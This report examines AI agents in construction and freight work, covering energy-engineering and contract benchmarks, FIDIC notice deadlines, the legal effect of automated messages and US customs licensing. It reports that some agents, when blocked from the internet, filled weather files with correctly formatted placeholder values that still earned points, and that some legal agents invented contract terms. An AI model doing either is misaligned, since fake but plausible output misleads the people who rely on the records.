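*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using six recent Claude and GPT models on eight projects that engineers had already completed, mostly on controlling or predicting how buildings use energy. With clear instructions, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100, and the engineers averaged 84. The agents met every requirement in 79 percent of runs. A run took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours of work per project.

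The engineers' success rate was 100 percent only because Jiang and colleagues rejected any project in which the engineer's own result missed a requirement. The nine minutes also exclude the time people need to write the instructions and check the results. The 143 graded runs cover six models at three settings on eight projects, or about one run per combination, so they don't show whether an agent would succeed a second time.

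Clear instructions made more difference than the choice of model. On seven of the projects, Jiang and colleagues also tested the agents on the engineers' original requests, and only 5 percent of those runs succeeded. After an AI reviewer questioned the engineers about missing details and rewrote the requests, 76 percent succeeded. Many of the failures on the original requests were in the form of the output, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, so the improvement came more from clearer requirements than from better engineering. Clarifying a request took the engineer a median of 65 minutes, which would be worthwhile for a task that an agent repeats every week but perhaps not for a single invoice.

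Adding the engineer's advice on how to do the work lowered the success rate from 79 to 68 percent. On a project to model a heat pump, the agent followed the advice step by step in 15 of the 18 runs that included it, and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven runs, the agent examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a way the pump operated in cold weather that the engineer had missed, and scored at least 99.5. This suggests that a contractor should specify the output and the checks in detail, and test any advice on method before making it standard.

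On a project to collect weather data, the test set-up blocked the GPT agents' internet access. In nine runs, the agents filled the files with placeholder values in the correct format, and the scoring program still gave those runs 50 points. If an agent filled in a daily log this way, the rainfall would look like any other entry, and the superintendent would have to check it against a weather station's figures to find out that it was a placeholder.

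## Drafting a construction contract and sending notices under it

In a 2025 test, AI tools drafted routine contracts about as reliably as experienced lawyers. Later tests suggest that models are worse at spotting problems or omissions in a contract. After signing, the contractor has to send notices by fixed deadlines, so an agent that waits too long for approval can cost the contractor as much as one that acts wrongly.

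### Four kinds of contract work

An agent can help with a construction contract in four ways, and each can go wrong differently:

- It can look for risky clauses, as Procore's contract review agent does. This doesn't alter any terms, but a contractor may sign because the list of risks was short.
- It can draft a subcontract, which has no effect until both firms agree to it. A mistake that nobody notices before then can last for the whole project.
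- It can prepare a change to agreed terms. The new wording may contradict a clause or appendix that the agent left alone.
- It can send a notice under a signed contract. A notice usually takes effect without the other side's agreement, and it often has a deadline.

### Finding the problem in a clause

Few published tests use construction contracts. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking international construction contract knowledge of large language models*, put 1,131 questions to 14 models. The models did well on questions that required expertise but struggled with basic concepts and factual details. Their answers were relevant, clear and professional, but fell significantly short in accuracy, completeness and referencing. This is a problem for contractors because deadlines are factual details. A model might explain well why a contract limits the time for claims but give the wrong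 number of days.

Giving the model the contract should help, though the model may still miss how the clauses interact. Zheng, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *A knowledge representation approach for construction contract knowledge modeling*, propose recording experts' knowledge in a structured form that constrains what the software does. Fu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Q&A system for international construction contracts driven by large language model*, combine a model with a knowledge graph, which stores concepts and the links between them. Such a graph could connect a clause on bad weather to a clause on notices, even if they share few words.

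*ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on other commercial contracts, across 41 categories of legal risk. Besides accuracy, it measures "laziness", which is how often a model wrongly answers that a contract has no related clause. This is worth measuring for construction contracts too. It is probably the worst kind of error for a contractor, because nothing prompts anyone to look for the clause.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) introduces a lightweight model for Japanese law and tests contract review and drafting separately, using twelve model contracts from the Japan Patent Office and the economy ministry. In the review test, the AI model receives a scenario and one clause the other side has proposed, and must list the risks to its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. A grader compares the answer with three to six points from the official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8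 percent of the points. The lightweight model covered 24.0 percent on a held-out part of the test. In the drafting test, the lightweight model wrote a whole contract from a term sheet, a list of the agreed business terms, and scored 82.9 percent.

The two tests score different things, so the size of the gap means little. Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, including its own, and sensible points that weren't in the commentary earned no credit. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because a drafter has a term sheet listing what to include, while a reviewer has to think of what is missing. Failure to do that was also the problem with the safety bulletin for the trench.

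### Drafting compared with lawyers

The best-known comparison of AI tools with lawyers comes from the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai. According to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), the group gave 30 drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. It counted a draft as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7 percent of the time, and the tools' drafts 57 percent on average. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3 percent and the best lawyer 70 percent, a difference of one task.

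The lawyers and the tools made different mistakes. When a task called for a 10 percent penalty, every tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9 percent. In another task, some of the company details were in a screenshot. The lawyer extracted all of them, while every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate details. In a subcontract, an error like that could mean naming the wrong company in a group, perhaps one with no money. The lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding unnecessary concessions.

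On high-risk tasks, 83 percent of the specialised legal tools' drafts contained explicit warnings, and none of the lawyers' drafts did. The difference may partly reflect habit, since a lawyer might raise such a risk in a phone call rather than in the draft. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task and the tools took seconds. The tasks were of junior to intermediate difficulty, so the results are weak evidence about negotiating the main contract for a hospital.

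Contract clauses written by small models score much lower under stricter grading. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models write about 8,900 clauses of 22 types, including subcontracting, insurance and indemnity. They scored each clause on nine qualities and counted only the lowest score, because a well-written clause with one unenforceable term is still unenforceable. By this standard, 23.9 percent of the clauses were ready to use and 22.9 percent were problematic or potentially unenforceable. Most of the rest were ambiguous or risky.

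GPT-5.4 Nano produced usable clauses 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Typical errors were omissions. One clause limited a supplier's liability to the fees paid but made no exception for fraud, and another required "commercially reasonable safeguards" without any measurable standard. The clauses were meant for technology contracts. A panel of three models graded them, and people checked about a tenth of the results. One of the graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had also written some of the clauses.

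The strongest agents meet nearly all of a task's requirements but usually miss at least one. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, and covers 24 areas of law, not only contracts. The leading agent in November 2026, Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4 percent of the requirements but earned 20.8 percent on the main score, which gives credit only for work that meets every requirement. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which runs Harvey's tasks with a different set-up and different graders, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the requirements and fully passed 27.1 percent of the tasks. Small chances of failure add up across requirements, as they do across the steps of a task. With 35 independent requirements and a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each, an agent would meet all of them about 27 percent of the time.

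Artificial Analysis also checks each document against its sources and gives no credit to work that contains a serious invention. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0 percent of the requirements, more than any other agent near the top of the table, but averaged 1.68 serious inventions per task. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its medium setting, averaged 0.03. A contractor that only checked a draft against a list of required terms could therefore prefer the agent that invents the most. The contractor would also need to check that every term came from the term sheet, the template or the main contract.

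A more relevant test may be coming. *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) adds 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts. Harvey claims that lawyers who used its review tool scored at least 5 percent higher than either lawyers or models alone, but it has an interest in that result. The construction lawyers in Building Design+Construction’s *Don’t rely on AI to write construction contracts, experts advise* (2025) find AI useful but advise against leaving a contract to it, because it invents facts and misrepresents cases.

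### Obligations that don't reach the subcontractor

A subcontract has to pass some of the contractor's obligations down to the subcontractor. If the owner requires a two-year guarantee on the doors and the door installer gives only one, the contractor is responsible for the second year. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often agents leave such obligations out of the subcontracts they draft.

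Copying the main contract's notice period into a subcontract can leave the contractor too little time to send its own notice. Suppose the main contract gives the contractor 28 days to notify the owner's side of a delay, and an agent puts the same 28 days in the subcontract. The installer discovers a blocked stairwell and notifies the contractor on the last permitted day. If the contractor's own supervisor should have noticed the blockage on the first day, the contractor now has only hours to send its notice. The subcontract needed a shorter period, perhaps seven or ten days. Software that only checked whether the two clauses matched would miss this error.

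Copied cross-references can fail in a similar way. A subcontract clause may begin "subject to Clause 20.2" when the subcontract has no such clause, or when its Clause 20.2 is about insurance. An ordinary program can confirm that every clause a contract refers to exists, but someone still has to check that each reference is to the right clause.

When an agent changes a signed contract, the reviewer also needs to see what it changed. Vals AI found that its graders couldn't assess some edits until it fixed the software to preserve Word's tracked changes, which show inserted and deleted text. A project manager who receives a copy without tracked changes has the same problem. If the agent shortened a notice period in the main text but left the old one in an appendix, the manager would see little sign of the change.

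### A delay claim with dates

FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, publishes standard contracts that firms use in many countries. Its 2017 Red Book is for works that the owner's side designs. Under it, a contractor that wants more time or money must first notify the Engineer, who administers the contract for the owner. The contractor must give this notice as soon as practicable, and no later than 28 days after it became aware, or should have become aware, of the event that gave rise to the claim. According to *Time and delays under FIDIC Red Book Edition 2017*, a claim for more time depends on following this procedure precisely.

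Suppose the owner has promised access to the north end of a site on Monday 1 March 2027, but another firm's crane is still standing there. The crane stays for 12 days and delays completion by 12 days. Under the contract, the contractor owes $10,000 for each day of late completion, and its idle crew costs $4,000 a day. A successful claim would be worth $168,000 to the contractor.

| Date | Day | Event |
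|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The superintendent finds the crane and records it in the daily log |
| 3 March | 2 | An agent drafts a notice and asks the project manager to approve it |
| 29 March | 28 | Last day for the notice |
| 30 March | 29 | The manager returns from the Easter weekend and approves the draft |
| 13 April | 43 | Last day for the Engineer to object that the notice was late |
| 24 May | 84 | Last day for the detailed claim |

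The contractor's notice is due by Easter Monday and goes out one day late. The holiday doesn't extend the deadline because FIDIC periods run in calendar days.

The contractor may still recover the money. *FIDIC 2017*, a commentary on the claims procedure, explains that the 2017 form no longer bars a late claim automatically. The Engineer has to give its own notice within 14 days, and even a timely notice may be invalid if it doesn't meet the contract's definition of one. If the Engineer misses the deadline, the contractor's notice counts as valid, though the owner can dispute this. If the Engineer objects in time, the contractor can argue that the lateness was excusable, for example because the owner already knew about the crane. If that argument fails, the contractor loses the $168,000. BCLP's *Time bars under FIDIC 2017* (2019), a law firm's note, describes a missed deadline of this kind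 as fatal regardless of the merits, provided that the clause is enforceable.

Other contracts and legal systems treat lateness differently. Under an older FIDIC form that Hughes (2019) describes, a contractor that gave late notice could still recover whatever the records made at the time could verify, so good daily logs could support a late claim. Under the 1999 form, a contractor that gives late notice loses the claim, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Sub-Clause 20.1*. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the 1999 form allows only 42 days for the detailed claim, half as long as the 2017 form. Some civil-law systems, such as Romania's, interpret the deadline more flexibly because of the duty of good faith. An agent that applies a single FIDIC rule without checking which edition and which country's law apply could give a contractor bad advice.

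The notice could also be on time but cite the wrong clause. Suppose it rained heavily on 1 March, and the agent's draft cites the clause on exceptional weather. Under the 2017 form, bad weather can entitle the contractor to more time but no money, whereas late access can entitle it to both. A notice that describes the crane but cites the weather clause will probably still be valid, because the notice has to describe the event and the legal basis isn't due until the detailed claim. But if the notice describes only the rain, the contractor hasn't given notice of the crane.

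Some contracts are stricter. In *Maeda v. Bauer* (2020), a Hong Kong dispute over work on a rail tunnel, the subcontract required the subcontractor to state the contractual basis of its claim by a deadline. The subcontractor stated one basis in time and then won in arbitration on a different one. The courts held that it couldn't recover on the second basis because it hadn't stated it by the deadline.

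### What waiting costs

In the Easter example, the approval step prevented the agent from sending anything wrong, but the contractor still lost its claim. A needless notice would have cost much less than the lost claim. If a notice costs $2,000, counting staff time and an awkward conversation with the owner, it is worth sending whenever it has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of saving a valid $168,000 claim.

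This calculation leaves out some of the harm from sending too many notices. A contractor that sends one every time it rains will annoy the owner, and the Engineer may start skimming them. A notice containing a false statement may also be used as evidence in a later dispute. So the calculation doesn't justify letting an agent send everything it drafts. But holding a draft for approval risks missing the deadline, so the contractor should decide who reviews drafts and when. Owners have the same problem, because the 2017 deadlines apply to their claims too. A firm that files customs declarations also has to weigh the risk of filing late against the risk of filing incorrectly.

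The simplest remedy is to send the approval request to more than one person. Within the 28 days available, the agent could ask the project manager on day 2, a deputy on day 7 and a director on day 14, showing each of them the date the claim expires.

A contractor could go further and approve in advance a short form of notice containing only the date, the place, the event and a statement that the contractor intends to claim. The agent would send it on day 25 unless someone had rejected it. This still lets the agent commit the contractor, but only in a narrow way, and a person would have had more than three weeks to stop it.

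The notice would also have to meet the contract's formal requirements. The 2017 form requires the sender to label it as a notice. An electronic notice must go through an agreed system, from the address assigned to the contractor's authorised representative. An agent that emailed the Engineer from its own address could meet the deadline and still fail to give valid notice.

### When an automated message binds the firm

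Suppose a contractor's AI purchasing agent emails a supplier to accept a quote for 40 doors, and the supplier's AI sales agent confirms the order. No person at either firm has seen the exchange. In most large economies, that alone probably won't let either firm escape the contract.

In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. It applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Its drafters were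 thinking of simpler, pre-programmed software, but their official comments leave courts free to extend the definition to programs that act autonomously.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The purchasing agent's order easily meets this condition because the contractor set the agent up to buy doors. The condition would be harder to meet if a stranger had broken into the contractor's account and placed the order.

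Under either Act, an automated exchange still needs an offer, an acceptance and reasonably definite terms to form a contract. The parties can also agree that only a signed document will bind them. A contractor that wants its agent to collect quotes but not accept them should tell suppliers this as well as writing it in the agent's instructions.

The reason for telling suppliers is apparent authority. Someone who has no permission to act for a firm can still bind it if the firm's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe they have permission. Suppose the purchasing agent has an internal limit of $10,000 but writes from the purchasing manager's address, and the contractor has paid for the agent's last six orders without comment. If the agent then orders $14,000 worth of doors, the supplier has good reason to think the order is authorized. The doctrine may not strictly apply to software.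 The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as its user's tool rather than as a legal agent. A court could therefore hold the contractor to the order more directly, as the contractor's own act.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law reached much the same position in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) publishes with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. The United Nations had already expressly recognised automated contracting in a 2005 convention, but the Model Law also covers systems whose output users can't predict, and it applies to changing or ending a contract as well as forming one.

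Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having sent an automated message. If they haven't, it is treated as sent by the person who uses the system to send it. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. A contractor that rents its agent from a software company would normally be that person, though it may have a separate claim against the company. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change who the sender is. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse breaking a legal rule, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract.

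### Correcting a mistake

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 4,000 doors instead of 40. Under Article 8, which countries may omit when they enact the Model Law, the supplier can't rely on the order if the contractor could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the contractor didn't expect it. A supplier that has seen drawings showing 40 doorways should know. If the agent orders 44 doors, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the contractor probably has to pay for the four spare doors.

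The first condition may cause more trouble with language models, because users know that the models make mistakes. A supplier could argue that a contractor should have expected an occasional absurd order. UNCITRAL's guide suggests asking the narrower question of whether the contractor could have expected this particular action in all the circumstances. No court appears to have decided the point yet.

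US law is less specific. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. An estimator who types an extra zero when ordering doors through a supplier's chatbot could cancel the order on this ground, as long as he tells the supplier promptly and doesn't keep or use the doors. A firm whose own agent makes the error doesn't get the same protection under this section. It has to rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

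A contract can settle many of these questions in advance. It can list the addresses that may send a binding message, exclude certain actions by software, and give each side a day to correct an obvious error. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute hasn't yet adopted it.

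### The airline's chatbot

An agent can also make its firm liable without forming or changing a contract. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger in British Columbia asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. This contradicted another page of the airline's website. He bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

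Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

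The decision has limited authority. It comes from a small-claims tribunal that relied on written submissions from an airline employee and the passenger, who represented himself. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision but considers it a useful reminder that companies are liable for their AI tools. In an exchange on an academic mailing list, Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, and Low (2024) asked which contract terms the airline had meant to rely on. The airline never submitted those terms, so the decision doesn't identify them and the airline's contract defence failed.

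Those missing terms matter most for construction. Suppose an owner's chatbot tells a contractor that it has 60 days to give notice of a delay, but the contract allows only 28. The contractor is a business with a signed contract and probably a lawyer, and the contract may state that only a signed amendment can change its terms. A court could well decide that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable, although it was reasonable for the grieving airline passenger in *Moffatt*. The part of *Moffatt* that applies best to construction is the rejection of the idea that a chatbot is responsible for itself, which agrees with both UETA and the Model Law.

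### Templates and signatures

Letting an agent draft on its own is easiest to justify when it works from approved templates. A contractor's lawyers write the clauses once, and the agent selects from them and fills in the names, dates, prices and scope of work. A simple program can then compare the draft with the approved text and list every difference. *ACORD* (2025), a dataset for testing whether software can find suitable precedent clauses, addresses the same concern about models that compose their own wording. The tools also copied agreed figures well in the comparison with lawyers. A contractor that issues 60 subcontracts on a project could save its staff many hours, and none of the drafts would bind it.

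Drafting from a template still requires judgement. An approved clause can be wrong for a particular job, as the copied 28-day notice period was, and a list of differences from the template wouldn't show it. The agent may also put the wrong company's name in an otherwise correct clause. Someone can correct either mistake in a minute before the contract is signed, but afterwards the contractor needs the other firm's agreement, and that firm may want something in return.

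Signing is also a good step to leave to a person because most subcontracts can wait two days without harm. However, a busy director may sign without reading, and then the contractor gets the delay without the protection. One way to reduce this risk is to give the director a single page showing the other company's registered name, the price, the dates, every departure from the template, and the subcontract's notice periods beside those in the main contract. The director would still have to read the page, but that would take a few minutes rather than an afternoon.

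## Agents in freight and customs filing

C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight transport, uses AI agents to quote prices, take orders and book delivery times, often in seconds, which is too fast for people to check every message. Customs declarations are harder to automate because US law restricts who may prepare them for others, and language models often choose the wrong tariff code.

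### From an email to a booked truck

C.H. Robinson owns very little transport equipment. It sells transport to customers, buys it from carriers and keeps the difference. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it managed about 37 million shipments that year for 75,000 customers. Much of the work involves answering emails. Microsoft supplies some of the company's AI services, and in a Microsoft customer story, a C.H. Robinson vice president claims that the company can now automate virtually any email transaction.

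C.H. Robinson launched its first generative AI agent in 2023, according to *C.H. Robinson delivers on AI, but investors still skeptical* in the trade publication FreightWaves. In March 2026, the company announced that its agents were delivering quotes in 32 seconds, processing orders in 90 seconds and scheduling appointments at 42,000 locations (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Other agents track freight, predict arrival times and handle documents and invoices.

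Some agents work together. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, a C.H. Robinson representative says that the orders agent gathers details about the freight and decides whether it should share a truck with other customers' goods. If so, another agent assigns it a class and code from a national list that carriers use. The company built the second agent for a July 2025 revision of that list.

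C.H. Robinson first used its missed-pickup agents for small and medium-sized customers, then extended them to other customers whose freight shares trucks. It claims a 42 percent reduction in unnecessary return trips.

### Volumes without an error rate

The number of agents is hard to interpret. The annual report for 2025 mentions "more than 30", but the March announcement, a few weeks later, mentions "hundreds". The increase may come from a new way of counting. FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* points out that there is no standard for how many agents a freight broker should have, so even the lower figure means little by itself.

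By April 2025, C.H. Robinson's agents had performed more than 3 million tasks, including over a million quotes and a million orders. Dave Bozeman, the chief executive, repeated the 3 million figure in a later McKinsey interview, *The Exchange*. Even if each task had been for a different shipment, the total would equal only about 8 percent of the company's shipments in 2025, and one shipment can involve several tasks. The agents may handle a much larger share now, but a May 2026 slide presentation (C.H. Robinson, 2026) gives the total only as "millions".

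Bozeman also said the order agent saves 600 hours a day, equal to about 75 people working eight hours each. He told Fortune (2026) that hundreds of people used to do jobs such as tracking loads. The company reports a productivity gain of more than 40 percent since the end of 2022, although it also credits changes to its processes and other automation.

C.H. Robinson analyzed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that when two of its AI agents handled the orders and appointments, shipments got to market 11 percent faster on average and on-time pickups improved by 7 percent. This doesn't show that the agents caused the improvement, because they may have handled the simpler shipments. A clear order for a familiar warehouse is easier for an agent to process and probably easier for a driver to collect. The company doesn't explain whether it adjusted for this.

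The company also gives few details about what its staff still do. The annual report mentions managing exceptions. The May slides assign "situational knowledge" and reasoning to people, but list "evaluating results" under data and technology. Neither the March announcement nor the annual report's description of the business gives an error rate for quotes, orders or appointments, or specifies how often an agent hands a shipment to a person.

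The productivity figures are indirect evidence that errors aren't overwhelming the staff. C.H. Robinson measures productivity in shipments per person per day, which would fall if employees had to redo a large share of the agents' work. But that figure wouldn't reflect errors that customers, drivers or warehouses had to deal with.

Outside accounts mostly cover business results. In Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI*, a Barclays analyst credits C.H. Robinson's AI with meaningful gains in efficiency and earnings. The company's operating income rose by 18.8 percent in 2025, while its adjusted gross profits, roughly revenue minus the cost of transport and goods, fell by 1.3 percent. That pattern is consistent with a company doing the same work at lower cost, but it doesn't show whether the agents book the right trucks.

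### A load of steel for a bridge

Suppose a contractor building a bridge in Michigan has bought steel girders from a fabricator in Ontario, Canada, and hired a crane for 7 a.m. on Thursday. On Monday, the contractor emails C.H. Robinson to ask for a quote to ship the girders to the site.

When a contractor emails C.H. Robinson for a price to ship girders, an agent reads the email for the origin, destination, date and load size. If the email doesn't give the girders' length, the agent should ask, because the girders may be too long for an ordinary trailer. If the agent guesses, it may quote too low a price, and then either someone has to call the contractor or C.H. Robinson loses money on the job.

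After the contractor accepts the price, an agent processes the order. This commits C.H. Robinson, because the company takes on certain responsibilities for the transport when it accepts an order, and an automated message can bind a firm. If the agent orders an enclosed trailer when the girders need a flatbed, the driver will notice at the fabricator's yard, and the girders will have to wait for another truck.

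The delivery appointment is harder to automate. A bridge site is temporary and probably isn't among the 42,000 locations with automatic appointments, so a person may have to call the superintendent. If someone records 1 p.m. instead of 7 a.m., the crane and its crew wait six hours. At an assumed $1,500 an hour, the wait would cost $9,000, perhaps more than the transport.

Before the girders can enter the United States, someone must also file a customs entry declaring what the goods are, what they are worth and how much duty is due. Missing information could hold the truck at the border and delay the crane. A wrong tariff code might not delay anything, and the contractor could finish the bridge before anyone questioned the code.

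| Step | Possible error | Who would probably notice first | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | The price assumes an ordinary trailer | The carrier, before pickup | A phone call or a smaller profit |
| Booking | The wrong kind of trailer | The driver, at pickup | A replacement truck and a lost day |
| Appointment | 1 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. | The site crew, on Thursday morning | An idle crane |
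| Customs entry | The wrong tariff code | A customs official, possibly much later | Unpaid duty, interest and a penalty |

### The importer's duty of reasonable care

US importers classify goods under the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, which gives each kind of product a ten-digit code. The first six digits are part of an international system, and the rest are specific to the United States. The code helps determine the rate of duty. The right code for the girders may depend on facts that aren't in the email, such as whether the fabricator has already cut, drilled and welded them for use in a bridge.

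*Title 19—Customs Duties*, the customs statute on the government's govinfo site, requires the importer of record to use reasonable care when it declares the value, classification and rate of duty in an entry. In this example, the contractor would be the importer of record because it is buying the girders, unless it had a licensed customs broker take on that role. Whoever certifies an electronic entry states that it is true and correct to the best of their knowledge and belief, and the entry is as binding as a signed document.

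Hiring an expert helps to show reasonable care but doesn't guarantee it. *Customs business and broker rules; HTSUS classification recommendations; disclaimers* (2022), a U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ruling on a supplier that gave its customers tariff codes, lists several ways to show care. An importer can ask CBP for a ruling, consult a customs broker or lawyer, or use its own experienced staff. It should also give the expert complete and accurate information. A contractor that described the girders to its broker only as "steel parts" would have a weak defence.

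The penalties depend on how careless the importer was and whether the mistake changed the duty. Suppose the girders are worth $400,000 and the wrong code has a duty rate five percentage points too low, so the contractor underpays by $20,000. Under the penalty rules published on govinfo, it must pay that duty and may also face a penalty of up to twice that amount ($40,000) for negligence or four times that amount ($80,000) for gross negligence. Neither penalty can exceed the goods' domestic value, which is also the limit for fraud.

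If the wrong code had the same duty rate as the right one, the maximum penalty for negligence would be 20 percent of the dutiable value. For these girders that is $80,000, twice the maximum for the negligent mistake that cost the government $20,000. A false statement breaks the rule only if it is material, but an importer can be penalized for a wrong code even when it doesn't change the duty owed.

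The law makes an exception for clerical errors that aren't part of a pattern of negligent conduct. Software that unintentionally repeats an initial clerical error doesn't by itself establish a pattern, even if it copies a clerk's mistyped digit into 200 entries. But if an agent reads a description and chooses the wrong code, the importer would probably struggle to call that a clerical error.

The importer also needs a record of how it chose the tariff code. In a negligence case, the government must prove the false statement or omission, but the importer must then prove that it wasn't negligent. A contractor acting as the importer would therefore want to show what description the agent received, which code the agent proposed and who checked that code.

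An importer can reduce its penalty by finding and reporting its own mistakes. If it tells CBP about a negligent error before a formal investigation begins, or before it knows of one, and pays the missing duty on time, the maximum penalty is the interest on that duty. An agent could help by comparing a firm's past entries and flagging similar goods filed under different codes. Staff would spend some time checking false alarms, but catching a real error could save the firm a penalty.

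### The broker's duty to supervise

The contractor may classify and declare its own imports without a licence. Anyone who does "customs business" for someone else generally needs one, according to eCFR's *Part 111—Customs Brokers*. To qualify, an individual must be a US citizen, be at least 21 years old and of good character, and score at least 75 percent on an examination. A company needs at least one officer who is a licensed broker. C.H. Robinson says in its annual report that its customs brokers are licensed and regulated.

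Licensed brokers must exercise responsible supervision and control over the customs business that their firms handle. This means enough supervision to ensure that the work is done properly, including that employees provide substantially the same quality of service as the law requires of the broker. When CBP judges whether a broker has done this, it may consider:

- the training and instructions that employees receive
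- whether enough licensed brokers are available for employees to consult
- how often a licensed broker audits the employees' work
- the share of the firm's customs transactions that are rejected

The rules define an employee as a person, so none of this was written for software. A broker could still apply much of this to an agent by giving the agent current tariff schedules and auditing a sample of its entries every week. The rejection rate would be a less useful guide, because a wrong code may be valid for another product and the entry may be accepted.

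Brokers can lose access to the filing system if CBP is dissatisfied with them. Law360's *Trade Court Won't Pause Broker's Customs Code Revocation* reports that the US Court of International Trade declined to restore a broker's access while he challenged his removal. Newsroom America reports that an interim CBP rule will give brokers additional verification duties from 5 January 2027.

### When classification software needs a licence

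The safest way to use an agent for construction records is often to have it draft and a person approve the result. Drafting customs documents, however, can itself require a licence, because the legal definition of customs business includes preparing any part of a document intended for CBP, "whether or not signed or filed by the preparer".

According to its later rulings, CBP applied this definition to software in 2009. An unlicensed company wanted to provide software that would determine the classification and other details of an entry, so that a licensed broker would only have to file it. CBP decided that the company would be conducting customs business because the software would direct the broker's work. It reached the same conclusion about a contractor that planned to scan shipping documents and extract the data needed for an entry.

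In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Use of an Unlicensed Data Entry Company; Customs Business* (2023), a licensed broker in Georgia asked whether an unlicensed overseas company could select data from shipping documents and enter it into the broker's filing software. CBP said no, even though the broker would audit and correct the data before filing, because selecting and entering the data was itself customs business. The agency also objected to giving the company access to confidential client records and warned that customs business must take place within US customs territory.

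Disclaimers have limited value. Hampton Products, which supplies goods to hardware retailers, gave its customers eight- or ten-digit codes for goods they were importing and told them to verify the codes themselves. CBP ruled in 2022 that this required a licence because the codes were for specific goods and would probably end up in an entry. CBP said an unlicensed company could provide a general database of codes with a meaningful disclaimer. Six-digit codes were also acceptable because an entry needs more digits.

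CBP applied the same reasoning to AI in January 2026. The ruling concerned a foreign platform that connected importers with brokers and offered a tool that suggested codes based on a product's name, material and use. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *CBP clarifies limits for importer services tech platforms*, the tool could suggest codes of up to six digits but couldn't provide eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had hired a broker through the platform. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, adds that such a tool may be permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from any brokerage service and has a meaningful disclaimer.

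These decisions restrict unlicensed companies that prepare entries for others, whether they use software or people. They don't prevent a licensed broker from using an AI tool in its own office, or an importer from using one for its own goods. Diaz (2026), in *Even AI Needs A License*, therefore overstates the ruling by describing it as drawing a "human-brokers-only" line.

The case is harder to judge when a broker rents an agent from a software company. If the broker's staff run the agent and decide on each code, it looks like ordinary office software. If the vendor runs the agent on its own computers and returns finished entry data, the vendor looks more like the scanning contractor in the 2009 ruling. CBP bases each ruling on the facts it receives, so a broker planning this would be wise to ask for a ruling first.

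### Accuracy at ten digits

Language models have done poorly at choosing complete tariff codes. *ATLAS* (2025) tested models on 200 products from CBP's published rulings and compared their answers with the agency's ten-digit codes. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that the researchers had adapted for the task, got all ten digits right for 80 products, or 40 percent.

They also scored the first six digits and calculated the average number of correct digits. These measures help show where a model goes wrong, but they can make it look more useful than it is, because a code with nine correct digits is still wrong. However, the last two digits mainly serve trade statistics, so some wrong answers may still have led to the right duty.

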